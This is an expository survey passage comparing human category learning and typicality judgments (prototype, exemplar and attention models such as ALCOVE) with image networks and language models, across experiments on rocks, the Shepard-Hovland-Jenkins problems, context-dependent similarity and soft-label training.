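The test included copies of some training pictures that the researchers had rotated, recropped and made lighter or darker. People classified the original training pictures best, then the altered copies, then new rocks. All three were about equally far from their category's average, so a pure prototype model predicts no difference. Adding a memory for exact repetitions to that model explains the advantage of the training pictures but not that of the altered copies. The exemplar model predicts both advantages and fit people's answers far better in both tests, although it underestimated how well people classified the new rocks.

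Memory for particular items can therefore still matter when people categorize natural pictures. Exemplar effects appeared when people had learned ten unfamiliar categories from 90 known pictures, but the CIFAR-10H results show that a few averages can predict how people label familiar things. These results are compatible. If a prototype model predicts someone's answers about cats, that person may have stored a prototype, or may have seen so many cats that prototype and exemplar models make nearly the same predictions.

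### The best and worst of five pictures

Inbar and Golan adapted Battleday and colleagues' design to typicality. Their best model predicted which of five pictures people chose as the most and least typical 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 32.75%. The judgments came from an existing dataset of 1,500 categories, each with one set of five pictures and 30 to 33 participants. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged to the category.

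The researchers used five vision transformers, a type of image network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. One was trained on category labels. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, SimCLR and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and SLIP combined both approaches. They fitted the three kinds of category model to each network's features, using labelled photographs from a large public collection.

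Each model gave every picture a score. For each of the 20 possible choices of a best and a worst picture, the researchers subtracted the worst picture's score from the best one's, then applied a softmax to the differences to get each choice's probability. For example, with only three pictures, scored 2, 1 and 0, there would be six possible choices, and the model would choose the first as best and the last as worst with probability 0.54.

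The model that best predicted typicality was a prototype model using features from the network trained on labels, though its lead over several others was not statistically significant. The linear-boundary models named objects more accurately but didn't predict typicality best. Lake and colleagues had found much the same with GoogLeNet, so better object recognition doesn't guarantee a more human typicality gradient.

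A score of 15.3% covers a little over a third of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling. It isn't comparable to Lake and colleagues' correlation of 0.67, because they averaged 30 people's ratings, which removes much of the individual disagreement, and used pictures selected for their variety. In the newer study, a model had to match both of one person's choices exactly. That study also covers about a hundred times as many categories, so the large gap it found is less likely to be due to peculiarities of a few categories, such as teapots or pillows.

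Reweighting, which had helped Peterson and colleagues so much, improved the fit only on the data used for fitting. Inbar and Golan suspect this is because each category had only one set of five pictures. They suggest collecting many more judgments, possibly on pictures synthesised with the help of the models, and developing theories that combine elements of all three accounts.

### What pictures alone may lack

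Researchers can directly ask models trained on both language and images for judgments. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several such models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They used a scaling program to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, then rotated and stretched each space to line up with one based on human ratings.

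OpenAI's GPT-4o closely matched people's judgments of a rock's lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but not of whether it was reddish or greenish (0.32). Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.75 on reddish versus greenish, and ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled photographs alone, scored 0.01.

Sanders and colleagues then used each space in Nosofsky's exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock classified 120 pictures. The table gives the percentage of variation explained, first with the eight dimensions alone and then with five extra features that people had rated, such as the presence of holes. The second version also had a separate weight for each dimension.

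| Source of the space | Eight dimensions | With extra features and weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human similarity ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted human classification better than human similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model provides a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have recognised some of the rock types and rated rocks of the same type as more alike, which would help predict the answers of people who had been learning those types. This explanation also fits the finding that GPT-4o's lead almost disappears once the exemplar model has the extra features, which earlier research had chosen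 because they help distinguish the types. Either way, the results concern rocks, whose categories depend a good deal on visible features.

Other categories depend more on human customs. Zhang (2025) trained monkeys to sort pictures of objects into two groups by more than ten different rules, including animate versus inanimate and natural versus man-made. In *Visual Categorization*, an *eLife* commentary on the work, Wang (2026) explains why new pictures are the important test. If a learner sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other, the rule could be birds versus fish or flying versus swimming. Where the learner then puts a penguin shows which rule it has inferred, since a penguin belongs with the flamingo under the first rule and with the tuna under the second.

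The monkeys extended many of the rules to new pictures but failed on culturally defined rules. According to Wang, this makes them more like networks trained on images alone than like humans. Vision and feedback seem to be enough for learning a distinction such as animate versus inanimate, but not for every category that people find natural. Monkeys lack both human language and everyday experience of using things as people do, so the comparison can't show which matters more. It also tests only which group a picture belongs to, so a network could pass the same test and still rank the typicality of each group's members quite differently from people.

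## Teaching networks new categories: learning experiments

Experimenters can teach people and a network the same invented categories and then compare their errors. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised a set of problems that researchers still use for this.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

The problems use eight objects that vary in shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small), divided into two categories of four. There are only six ways to divide them if divisions that differ only by swapping features count as the same.

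In Type I, one feature determines the category, so the squares might be in one category and the triangles in the other. Type II depends on two features together. For example, black squares and white triangles are in one category, and white squares and black triangles are in the other. Types III, IV and V follow a one-feature rule with exceptions. In Type V, the squares might be in one category and the triangles in the other, except that the small white square and the small white triangle are swapped. In Type VI, changing any single feature moves an object into the other category, so a learner more or less has to memorize all eight objects.

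People found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. The original study had only six participants, but *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) found the same order with 120 students. In Types III to V, students made fewer errors on objects that never broke the rule, and they made the most errors on Type V's exceptions. Like odd numbers, these categories have exact boundaries, but some members are easier to classify than others.

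Type II is surprisingly easy, given that it puts a black square and a white triangle in the same category even though they have little in common. The table compares the students' errors with the average probability of a correct answer in the generalized context model, which stores all eight objects. When attention is divided evenly, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The last column uses the division of attention that gives the highest score.

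| Type | Students' errors | Model, even attention | Model, best attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| II | 3.2% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| III | 6.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| IV | 6.5% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| V | 7.5% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| VI | 14.3% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

When a learner attends equally to size, shape and colour, Type II is the second hardest to learn. It becomes the second easiest if the learner ignores size, treating large and small black squares as identical, and gives more attention to shape and colour. Ignoring a feature doesn't help with Types IV and VI, where all three matter equally.

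### An exemplar network that learns what to attend to

Kruschke's *ALCOVE* describes a network that learns this division of attention; the full model appeared in 1992. Its input nodes hold an object's features, and each has an adjustable attention strength. The middle layer has one node for each training item, and that node's response depends on how similar the current object is to the item, calculated as in the generalized context model. Each category's output is a weighted sum of these responses. After every answer, the network slightly adjusts the output weights and attention strengths to reduce its error. Attention therefore shifts towards features that make members of the same category more alike and members of different categories less alike.

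ALCOVE accounted for 95.5% of the variation in the error rates that Nosofsky and colleagues recorded during learning, while three rival models accounted for 84.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers switched off attention learning, ALCOVE's figure fell to 85.3%, and Type II became harder for it to learn than Types III and IV. This is good evidence that storing examples doesn't explain the human order of difficulty without learned attention.

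Ordinary networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Each middle node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs rather than representing a particular training item. Because no single number controls how much size matters, the network can learn a boundary based on both shape and size as readily as one based on shape alone. People usually take longer to learn such mixed boundaries. ALCOVE also takes longer to learn them, because it can only raise or lower attention to whole features.

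*Human Category Learning* (1993) found that a standard backpropagation network, unlike people, did not attend selectively to features and could be too sensitive to linear boundaries. A linear boundary can separate the categories in Type IV but not in Type II, so this sensitivity would favour Type IV, which people find harder. The network also lost what it had learned when it trained on new items, whereas ALCOVE did not.

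Adding attention to another kind of model doesn't necessarily make it match the human order of difficulty. Nosofsky and colleagues tried this with a model that learns from combinations of features, such as "black square". It still learned Type III almost as easily as Type II, apparently because it used every helpful cue at once, while people may concentrate on a few. ALCOVE also has the advantage of receiving shape, colour and size as separate inputs. A network given only pixels would have to learn these features before it could attend to them.

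### Practice on problems that a language model invented

ALCOVE starts each problem with no experience, but people have learned thousands of categories before they enter a laboratory. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, gave a network comparable practice. They had Claude 2, an Anthropic language model from 2023, invent classification problems with three, four or six features, about 10,000 of each. One task was to tell healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein. Claude 2 also wrote the numerical examples and their labels.

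The researchers compared the invented problems with 28 real datasets to check that they were realistic. A simple linear classifier levelled off at about 75% accuracy on both the invented and the real problems, but reached almost 100% on artificial problems with random linear boundaries. In both the invented and the real problems, features were often correlated and a few of them provided much of the predictive information.

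The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It predicted an item's category, received the right answer, and went on to the next item. Training adjusted its weights to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_{1:t},\, y_{1:t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is an item and $y_t$ its category. Each prediction could thus use the current item and all the earlier items with their answers. After 500,000 rounds, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could learn a new category only from the examples in front of it.

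None of this training used human choices. To compare the network with people, Jagadish and colleagues fitted an inverse temperature, a number that controls how decisively the network chooses. On the six types, the network trained on realistic problems had learning curves much closer to people's (mean squared error of 0.03) than the same kind of network trained on the artificial linear problems (0.26). For the second network, Type II was as hard as Type VI. The first network still learned faster than people and stopped improving after four blocks of 16 trials.

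The researchers also compared how well different models predicted individual choices in a later experiment with Types I to IV. They estimated that their network was the best model for 43% of participants and a clustering model from 1991 was best for 41%. Each estimate had a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the network had no clear advantage.

On Smith and Minda's categories with exceptions, the network became more exemplar-like with practice, as people do. But the prototype model fitted people better for the first five 56-trial blocks, whereas the exemplar model fitted the network better from the second block. A follow-up study, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), describes the two models' fits to the network as indistinguishable at the start. The network thus changed in the same direction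 as people but without a clear prototype phase. Its fitted inverse temperature averaged 0.09. If this value multiplies the log odds, as is usual, it turns 99% confidence into about 60%, so the network had to become far less decisive to resemble people.

A learner's shift from prototype-like to exemplar-like responses is weak evidence of how it stores categories, because any learner that picks up the general pattern before the exceptions will show this shift. The system in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) also misclassifies the exceptions early on and gets them right later.

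In a stricter test, people who had learned the 5-4 categories classified seven new items without feedback. The network favored the same category as people on six of the items. On the seventh, it answered at about chance, while people mostly chose B. The network showed this pattern after two blocks of training, whereas people needed at least 16.

### Examples in a prompt

Jagadish and colleagues also gave some of these tasks to Claude 2 itself. After three blocks it made no errors on most of the six types, but it made more errors on Type II than on Types III, IV and V, as does an exemplar model that gives equal attention to every feature. On Smith and Minda's categories, its responses were completely exemplar-like after the second block. Both results would make sense if Claude 2 compared each new item with the earlier ones but didn't learn which features to ignore. Claude 2 predicted human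 choices less well than the small network did.

The way transformers use a prompt offers a possible explanation. In a step called attention, the network compares the current item with earlier material and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{e^{\gamma\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, q\cdot k_j}}\, v_i.$$

Here $q$ is a list of numbers for the current item, $k_i$ is one for earlier item $i$, $v_i$ is the information that the earlier item passes on, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the best matches dominate. (This "attention" weights items in the prompt, while attention in ALCOVE weights features.)

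Suppose $v_i$ is 1 for examples of category A and 0 for examples of B. The output is then A's share of the total similarity, which is the choice rule of the exemplar model. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the products $q \cdot k_i$ are 2 and 1 for two A items and 0 for a B item. The similarities are then 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the output is 10.11/11.11, or 0.91. *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) derives the same operation from a memory model that retrieves stored patterns from partial cues.

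The same formula can also produce prototype-like behaviour. When $\gamma$ is small, $e^{\gamma q\cdot k_i}$ is close to $1 + \gamma q\cdot k_i$, so the total similarity to the $n_A$ examples of A is roughly

$$n_A\,(1 + \gamma\, q\cdot \bar{k}_A),$$

where $\bar{k}_A$ is their average. Individual examples no longer matter except through that average. The architecture therefore doesn't settle which kind of learner a model will be. Language models also apply many such steps in succession, and could combine them to follow a rule.

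Zhao's experiments suggest that similarity in meaning isn't always the kind that matters when choosing examples for a model. OpenAI's Codex was asked to analyse the grammar of sentences. Replacing random examples with ones close in meaning to the test sentence raised its score only from 71.2 to 72.1 on a standard collection, and lowered it from 58.4 to 57.4 on biomedical articles.

The Claude 2 results are direct evidence of how a large language model learns categories, but they may not apply to current models. Newer models can reason in writing before they answer, which might help them find the rule in Type II. They may also recognise the experiment because it is famous. To make recognition less likely, experimenters could use invented features. They could also compare answers to items 1010 and 1110 of the 5-4 categories, for which the prototype and exemplar models make different predictions.

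Tests of a model's representations can't replace such an experiment. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted language models' representations of everyday things into categories, with 90.9% accuracy using a prototype method and 87.5% using an exemplar method. Averaging each category's members is evidently good enough for this task, but the researchers applied both methods from outside the models, so the result doesn't show which one a model uses.

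### Endings for invented words

A language model also learns categories during its original training, and these are easier to study when the training text is public. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) examined how GPT-J, an open model, turns adjectives into nouns. English adjectives ending in "-able" very regularly take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" very regularly take "-ness", as in "selfishness", but adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two.

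The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings and checked that none occurred in GPT-J's training text. They trained two much simpler models on the real adjectives and nouns in that text. One inferred rules from patterns in how the words sound, and the other, the generalized context model, compared each invented word with stored words. Each model had two versions, one that counted each distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence.

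All the versions made the same predictions for the regular endings, so they agreed with GPT-J equally well. For the variable endings, the table shows how often each version matched GPT-J's choices and the majority choices of 22 English speakers.

| Predictor | GPT-J, "-ive" | GPT-J, "-ous" | People, "-ive" | People, "-ous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, distinct words | 65.8% | 65.7% | 72% | 56% |
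| Rules, every occurrence | 66.2% | 61.3% | 68% | 52% |
| Exemplars, distinct words | 62.2% | 61.0% | 76% | 64% |
| Exemplars, every occurrence | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | | | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | | | 44% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best, though its lead over the equivalent rule model was significant only for "-ous". The invented adjective "pepulative" shows the effect of counting every occurrence. Of the nouns formed from real adjectives in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", which favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" 26 times, and both GPT-J and this exemplar model predicted "pepulativeness".

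Hofmann and colleagues also found that, among real words, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred often in its training text than about rare ones. This held even for nouns formed from adjectives ending in "-ish", which regularly take "-ness". If GPT-J applied a rule that adds "-ness" to every such adjective, a word's frequency would not affect the model's confidence. The researchers conclude that GPT-J generalizes by analogy with remembered words and not by rules.

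The frequency effect is strong evidence against a pure rule, but the evidence for exemplars is weaker. The best model matched GPT-J on about 70% of the variable words, and guessing would have matched half. The study didn't include a prototype model, so we can't tell whether GPT-J relies on individual words or on a few summaries that common words dominate.

People's judgments matched the exemplar model that counts each distinct word once, so a frequent word apparently influences how they treat a new word no more than a rare one does. GPT-4, though newer and stronger than GPT-J, agreed with people even less often. A model can therefore learn from examples, as people do, and still make different judgments because it counts the examples differently.

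### Learning without labels, and from statements

In most of these experiments, the learner is told the right answer after every guess, but children see many animals before anyone names them. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) tested whether prototypes help in that situation. They trained networks to compress unlabelled pictures into short lists of numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They compared a standard version with one designed to cluster the lists around a set of prototypes, which it learned during training.

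The researchers then added labels and classified each new picture by its nearest labelled neighbours. On handwritten digits, the network with 500 prototypes was right 98.1% of the time, against 94.2% for the standard network. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best prototype version was right 42.2% of the time, against 41.3% for the standard network. Removing the four categories that people had found hardest to agree on widened the gap to five points, with 56.7% against 51.7%.

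Prototypes could also reduce accuracy. When the researchers blurred the boundaries between digits with a particular level of noise, a network with 20 prototypes fell to 68.1%, compared with 80.3% for the standard network. Assuming that data form clusters therefore helps mainly when the data are clustered. The study didn't compare the networks' errors with people's, so it is evidence about when prototypes are useful, and only indirectly about whether people form them.

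People also learn categories from what others say. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) imitated this in *LECAT* by adding two invented groups to a collection of simple stories: "pezzdens", who are fast, and "valins", who are poor. They trained small language models from scratch on different versions of the stories. Some versions repeated the bare generalization, while others described individual members, exceptions, or conditions that strengthened or weakened it.

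Models trained only on the repeated generalization were worse at adjusting their predictions to the circumstances, while models trained on a mixture of all the kinds of statement learned more robust knowledge. Mun and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger open models, which used an association less flexibly when the training text contained verbatim statements of it, such as "airplanes are fast". Models of every size still had difficulty with flexibility, including the simple inference that an airplane with a broken engine probably isn't fast.

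## Whether models change similarity and category structure with context

An image network normally gives each photograph one embedding, regardless of what other pictures are in view or what the user wants to know, so the similarity between two photographs is also fixed. People's judgments change with the situation. For example, Roth and Shoben's readers ranked milk above tea when the setting was a truck stop. The embeddings in a language model's later layers do depend on the surrounding text, but they may not change in the way people's judgments do.

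### A dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tested whether letting similarity depend on context helps to predict which image people choose as the odd one out. Given photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a network might group the canoe with the cart, as vehicles, and choose the dog. People chose the canoe when the context was a photograph of a deer.

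Their data came from a collection that Brett Roads and Bradley Love published in 2021. Participants saw nine photographs in a grid and picked the two most similar to the one in the centre. Born and colleagues turned each response into six odd-one-out problems. Each problem contained the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones, which counted as the odd one out. The central photograph served as the context.

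They left the image networks unchanged and added two adjustable steps. The first transforms every embedding in the same way, regardless of context, and rescales it to length 1. The second computes a table of weights, $A_c$, from the embedding of the context photograph $c$, and uses it to compare photographs $i$ and $j$:

$$s_{ij\mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the transformed embeddings. If $A_c$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is ordinary cosine similarity.

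Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart's cosine similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding a deer as context doubles the weight of the first number and halves that of the second, the cart's weighted similarity becomes 0.4 to the canoe and 1.2 to the dog, so the canoe is the odd one out. Peterson and colleagues also reweighted features, but used the same weights for every comparison within a set of pictures.

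The table gives the proportion of people's choices that each version predicted on about 126,000 held-out trials. Guessing would score 0.333. The "human-aligned" networks had already been fitted to human similarity judgments with a method called AligNet.

| Network | Unchanged | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (pictures alone) | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
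| SigLIP (pictures with captions) | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT (category labels) | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

For the human-aligned DINOv2, fitting a transformation that ignores context added 2 percentage points, and using the context added another 9. The step that uses context is a single linear layer, so the fixed embeddings must already contain much of the information it needs. The networks don't use that information by themselves; the added steps learned to use it from about a million trials.

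The design of the problems allows a simpler explanation. The right answer is always a photograph that the participant had passed over as less similar to the central one. A network with fixed similarities could therefore often succeed by choosing whichever photograph is least like the context, which for the deer would presumably be the canoe. Born and colleagues don't report how well that rule does. Their version without context never receives the central photograph, so the comparison shows that the photograph is informative, but not that similarity between the other pictures has to change. They do acknowledge a related problem, that participants in the original task were never asked whether the two photographs they chose resembled each other.

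They name other limits too. Only one participant judged each trial, so the model learned from individual choices rather than from how choices varied across people. The weights can stretch the space in any direction, including arbitrary mixtures of features, whereas people mostly shift attention between whole features such as shape and colour. The formula gives the same result when $i$ and $j$ are swapped, so it can't reproduce asymmetric judgments like those about North Korea and China.

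### Categories for a purpose

Context can also determine which categories a picture belongs to. A photograph of a child drinking in a bedroom belongs with other pictures of drinking when someone sorts by action, and with other pictures of homes when they sort by location. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) starts from Barsalou's ad hoc categories, such as things to sell at a garage sale.

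The OAK method works with CLIP, which processes a picture as a series of patches. OAK adds a few lists of numbers, called context tokens, to the patches, which affect the features CLIP extracts from the picture. For each way of sorting the pictures, training adjusts a separate set of tokens without changing CLIP. OAK receives 16 labelled photographs for each of half the categories, plus many unlabelled ones. It finds the other categories partly by clustering similar pictures and partly by matching the clusters with names that a language model suggests.

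The table shows accuracy on photographs of people, across both the labelled and the undiscovered categories. The last column is the percentage of 127 photographs that each method sorted correctly in all three ways.

| Method | Action | Location | Mood | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with names suggested by a language model | 65.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| CLIP with the true names | 86.7 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 38.3 |
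| Clustering of CLIP's original embeddings | 60.2 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 47.7 |
| CLIP retrained to discover categories | 78.3 | 77.8 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| OAK | 86.9 | 85.9 | 78.4 | 70.3 |

OAK did best in every column, though it barely beat CLIP given the true names on action. Wang and colleagues emphasise its 87.4% accuracy on new categories of mood, which they report as more than 50% ahead of CLIP and the retrained version. Clustering CLIP's original embeddings scored 78.2% on those categories, so OAK led the best alternative by about 9 points.

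These results are good evidence that one frozen network can support several ways of sorting the same pictures, but much weaker evidence about ad hoc categories. Action, location and mood are familiar ways of describing a photograph, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the garage-sale category. They also scored answers against all-or-nothing labels, so a network could score perfectly without any typicality gradient. Barsalou's students could rank ways to escape the Mafia after reading one short story, whereas OAK needs labelled examples and a new round of training for each context.

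### Drawing concepts out of a language model

A prompt can give a language model new context without further training. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* uses this to elicit a model's representation of a concept. The prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it describes, and ends with a new description and an arrow. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". The researchers took the embedding at the final arrow, just before the model produced a word, as the model's representation of the concept. This avoids the ambiguity of words with several meanings, such as "bat".

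Llama 3 70B gave the right word for a description 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. When the only example paired the description being tested with a wrong word, the model copied that word. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The overall pattern of similarities was much more stable. The researchers compared the similarities among everyday objects under different prompts. The pattern from a prompt with one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern from 120 examples, and the pattern from 24 examples correlated at 0.97. They describe this as convergence on a context-independent structure and consider it a sign of abstraction. This is not evidence that the model lacks human context dependence, because the examples were randomly chosen definitions, which would give a person little reason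 to change their mind about whether a cup is like a mug.

A second experiment varied the context more meaningfully. People had rated the members of nine categories on features such as size, speed and danger, in 52 combinations of category and feature. A cheetah might rate highest among animals for speed but only middling for size. For each combination, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the two extreme cases, such as the whale and the ant for animals' size. They subtracted the ant's representation from the whale's to get a direction from small to large, then ranked all the animals along it.

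The median Spearman correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and it exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. Allowing for noise in the ratings raises the median to 0.87. Leaving out the two animals shown in the prompt lowers the uncorrected median only to 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on the prompt having included the extremes. The poorest match was for the age of clothing.

This is strong evidence that the model's representations contain many different orderings of the same items, and that a short prompt can bring out the relevant one. But the test is easier than Roth and Shoben's, because the researchers named the feature, supplied both ends of the scale and computed the direction themselves. Someone reading the sentence about the truck stop has to work out for themselves what matters about a drink there. Older word embeddings, which can't respond to a prompt, also produce such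 orderings when researchers subtract "small" from "big", although Llama did better for most combinations.

The study's other comparisons with people used representations that stayed the same from one judgment to the next. On odd-one-out problems about everyday objects, the model's similarities predicted 52.4% of people's choices, against a noise ceiling of 67.7%. Errors were most frequent where people had relied on colour, which is unsurprising because the model was trained only on text and the participants had seen pictures. The prototype method's slight advantage over the exemplar method in sorting these representations into categories also came from one kind of prompt, so we can't tell from it whether a category's prototype changes with the situation.

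### When the order matters

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built Tversky's asymmetric formula into networks. The formula compares sets of features, but training requires quantities that change smoothly, so they represent each feature as a list of numbers, like an embedding. An item has a feature if the dot product of the item's embedding and the feature is positive. The network learns the features and the formula's three weights along with its other parameters.

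Suppose an ostrich scores 2, 1 and −1 on three features, and a robin scores 2, 3 and 4. They share the first two features, and adding the smaller score for each gives 3. The ostrich lacks the third feature, on which the robin scores 4. With the weights used earlier for North Korea and China (1, 0.8 and 0.2), the similarity of the ostrich to the robin is 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2, while that of the robin to the ostrich is 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2.

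Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-50 with a layer of this kind. On photographs of bird species, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9% when they trained only that layer, but only from 83.6% to 83.7% when they trained the whole network. The new layer also had more parameters. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the change improved next-word prediction when training started from scratch, and one version did so with 35% fewer parameters. The change slightly worsened the best-performing version, which started from OpenAI's released weights.

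In the trained bird classifier, the photograph's unshared features counted for more than those of the category's prototype, as Tversky proposed. This result is suggestive, but the study measured how well the networks did their tasks and did not compare their similarities with human ratings. The formula's weights also stay fixed after training, so such a network can treat the two orders of comparison differently without being any more sensitive to context.

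Language models read one name before the other, so they can respond to order without a special layer. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 21 pairs of countries from a study by Tversky and Itamar Gati and asked them to rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 20. In the original study, people gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. The researchers tested each model with three wordings and four randomness settings, for a total of 96 combinations.

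Uprety and colleagues count nine combinations with a significant asymmetry in the human direction and no significant difference when one prompt contained both orders, but their table lists only eight. At their 5% threshold, about five of the 96 tests would be significant by chance if order had no effect. GPT-4 showed the effect at one setting with one wording. The results are therefore poor evidence that these models shared the human asymmetry. All eight models are also now old.

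### Pet fish again

Combining two words is another way to supply context. In "pet fish", for example, "pet" changes which fish come to mind. The combination can also bring up ideas that neither word does alone. *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (2013) cites an experiment in which people often responded to "pet human" with "slave", but not to "pet" or "human" alone.

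A guppy is a more typical example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. *A Compositional Explanation of the Pet Fish Phenomenon* (2015) shows how embeddings could account for this. It treats "pet" in "pet fish" as an adjective, represented by a matrix that transforms the embedding of "fish", and measures typicality by cosine similarity.

For example, let the first number in an embedding stand for living in people's homes and the second for swimming. If "fish" is (0.2, 1), "pet" as a noun is (1, 0.1) and "guppy" is (1, 1), the guppy's similarity is 0.83 to "fish" and 0.77 to "pet". Now suppose the adjective "pet" adds 0.8 times the second number of "fish" to the first. "Pet fish" is then (1, 1), and the guppy's similarity to it is 1, which is higher than its similarity to either "pet" or "fish". Fuzzy set theory's standard rule can't produce this result. But the numbers were chosen to make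 the example work, and a model trained on text might combine the words differently.

Category knowledge can also be written by hand instead of learned. *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (2018) specifies that typical pets are affectionate and warm, with probability 0.8 each, and that typical fish are unaffectionate with probability 0.8. The system discards contradictory combinations of properties and derives that a typical pet fish is scaly, not warm and not affectionate. This answer is sensible, but it comes from applying logic to properties that people supplied, so it is not evidence of what a network learns.

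Few, if any, studies appear to have tested current language models on such combinations. A convincing test would have both people and models rate the same animals as pets, as fish and as pet fish. It would also need less famous combinations, because a model may have read that guppies are the standard example.

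## Training networks on graded human judgments

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from all-or-nothing labels or from text, and researchers compared them with people after training. When researchers fitted weights to human judgments, they usually left the network unchanged. They can instead include graded judgments in the training signal, so that the network's parameters adjust to them.

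### A photograph that is 70% cat

Suppose 70% of people call a blurred photograph a cat and 30% call it a dog. An ordinary label records only the majority answer. A soft label keeps the proportions, and the network's error becomes

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of people who chose category $c$ and $q_c$ is the network's probability for it. With the ordinary label "cat", only the cat term remains. The table compares the two errors for three invented networks.

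| Network's probabilities: cat, dog, truck | Error with the label "cat" | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.70, 0.01, 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.63 |

With the ordinary label, the most confident network scores best and the other two score the same, although one ranks dog second and the other ranks truck second. With the soft label, the network whose probabilities are closest to people's answers scores best.

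Training changes each category's logit in proportion to $p_c - q_c$, the label's probability for that category minus the network's. When the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, training on the ordinary label still raises it slightly, while training on the soft label lowers it and raises "dog". The soft-label error reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities equal people's proportions. The error exceeds that minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so training on soft labels directly targets the spread of people's answers.

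### Soft labels from CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained eight types of image network on the CIFAR-10H photographs, using either the human soft labels or the ordinary ones. They then tested the networks on several other image collections, including ImageNet-Far, which contained unusual members of the same categories, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

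Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other photographs from the original collection, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. The gains were small but appeared for every network and every collection. The networks' second-ranked answers also matched people's about 5% better. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

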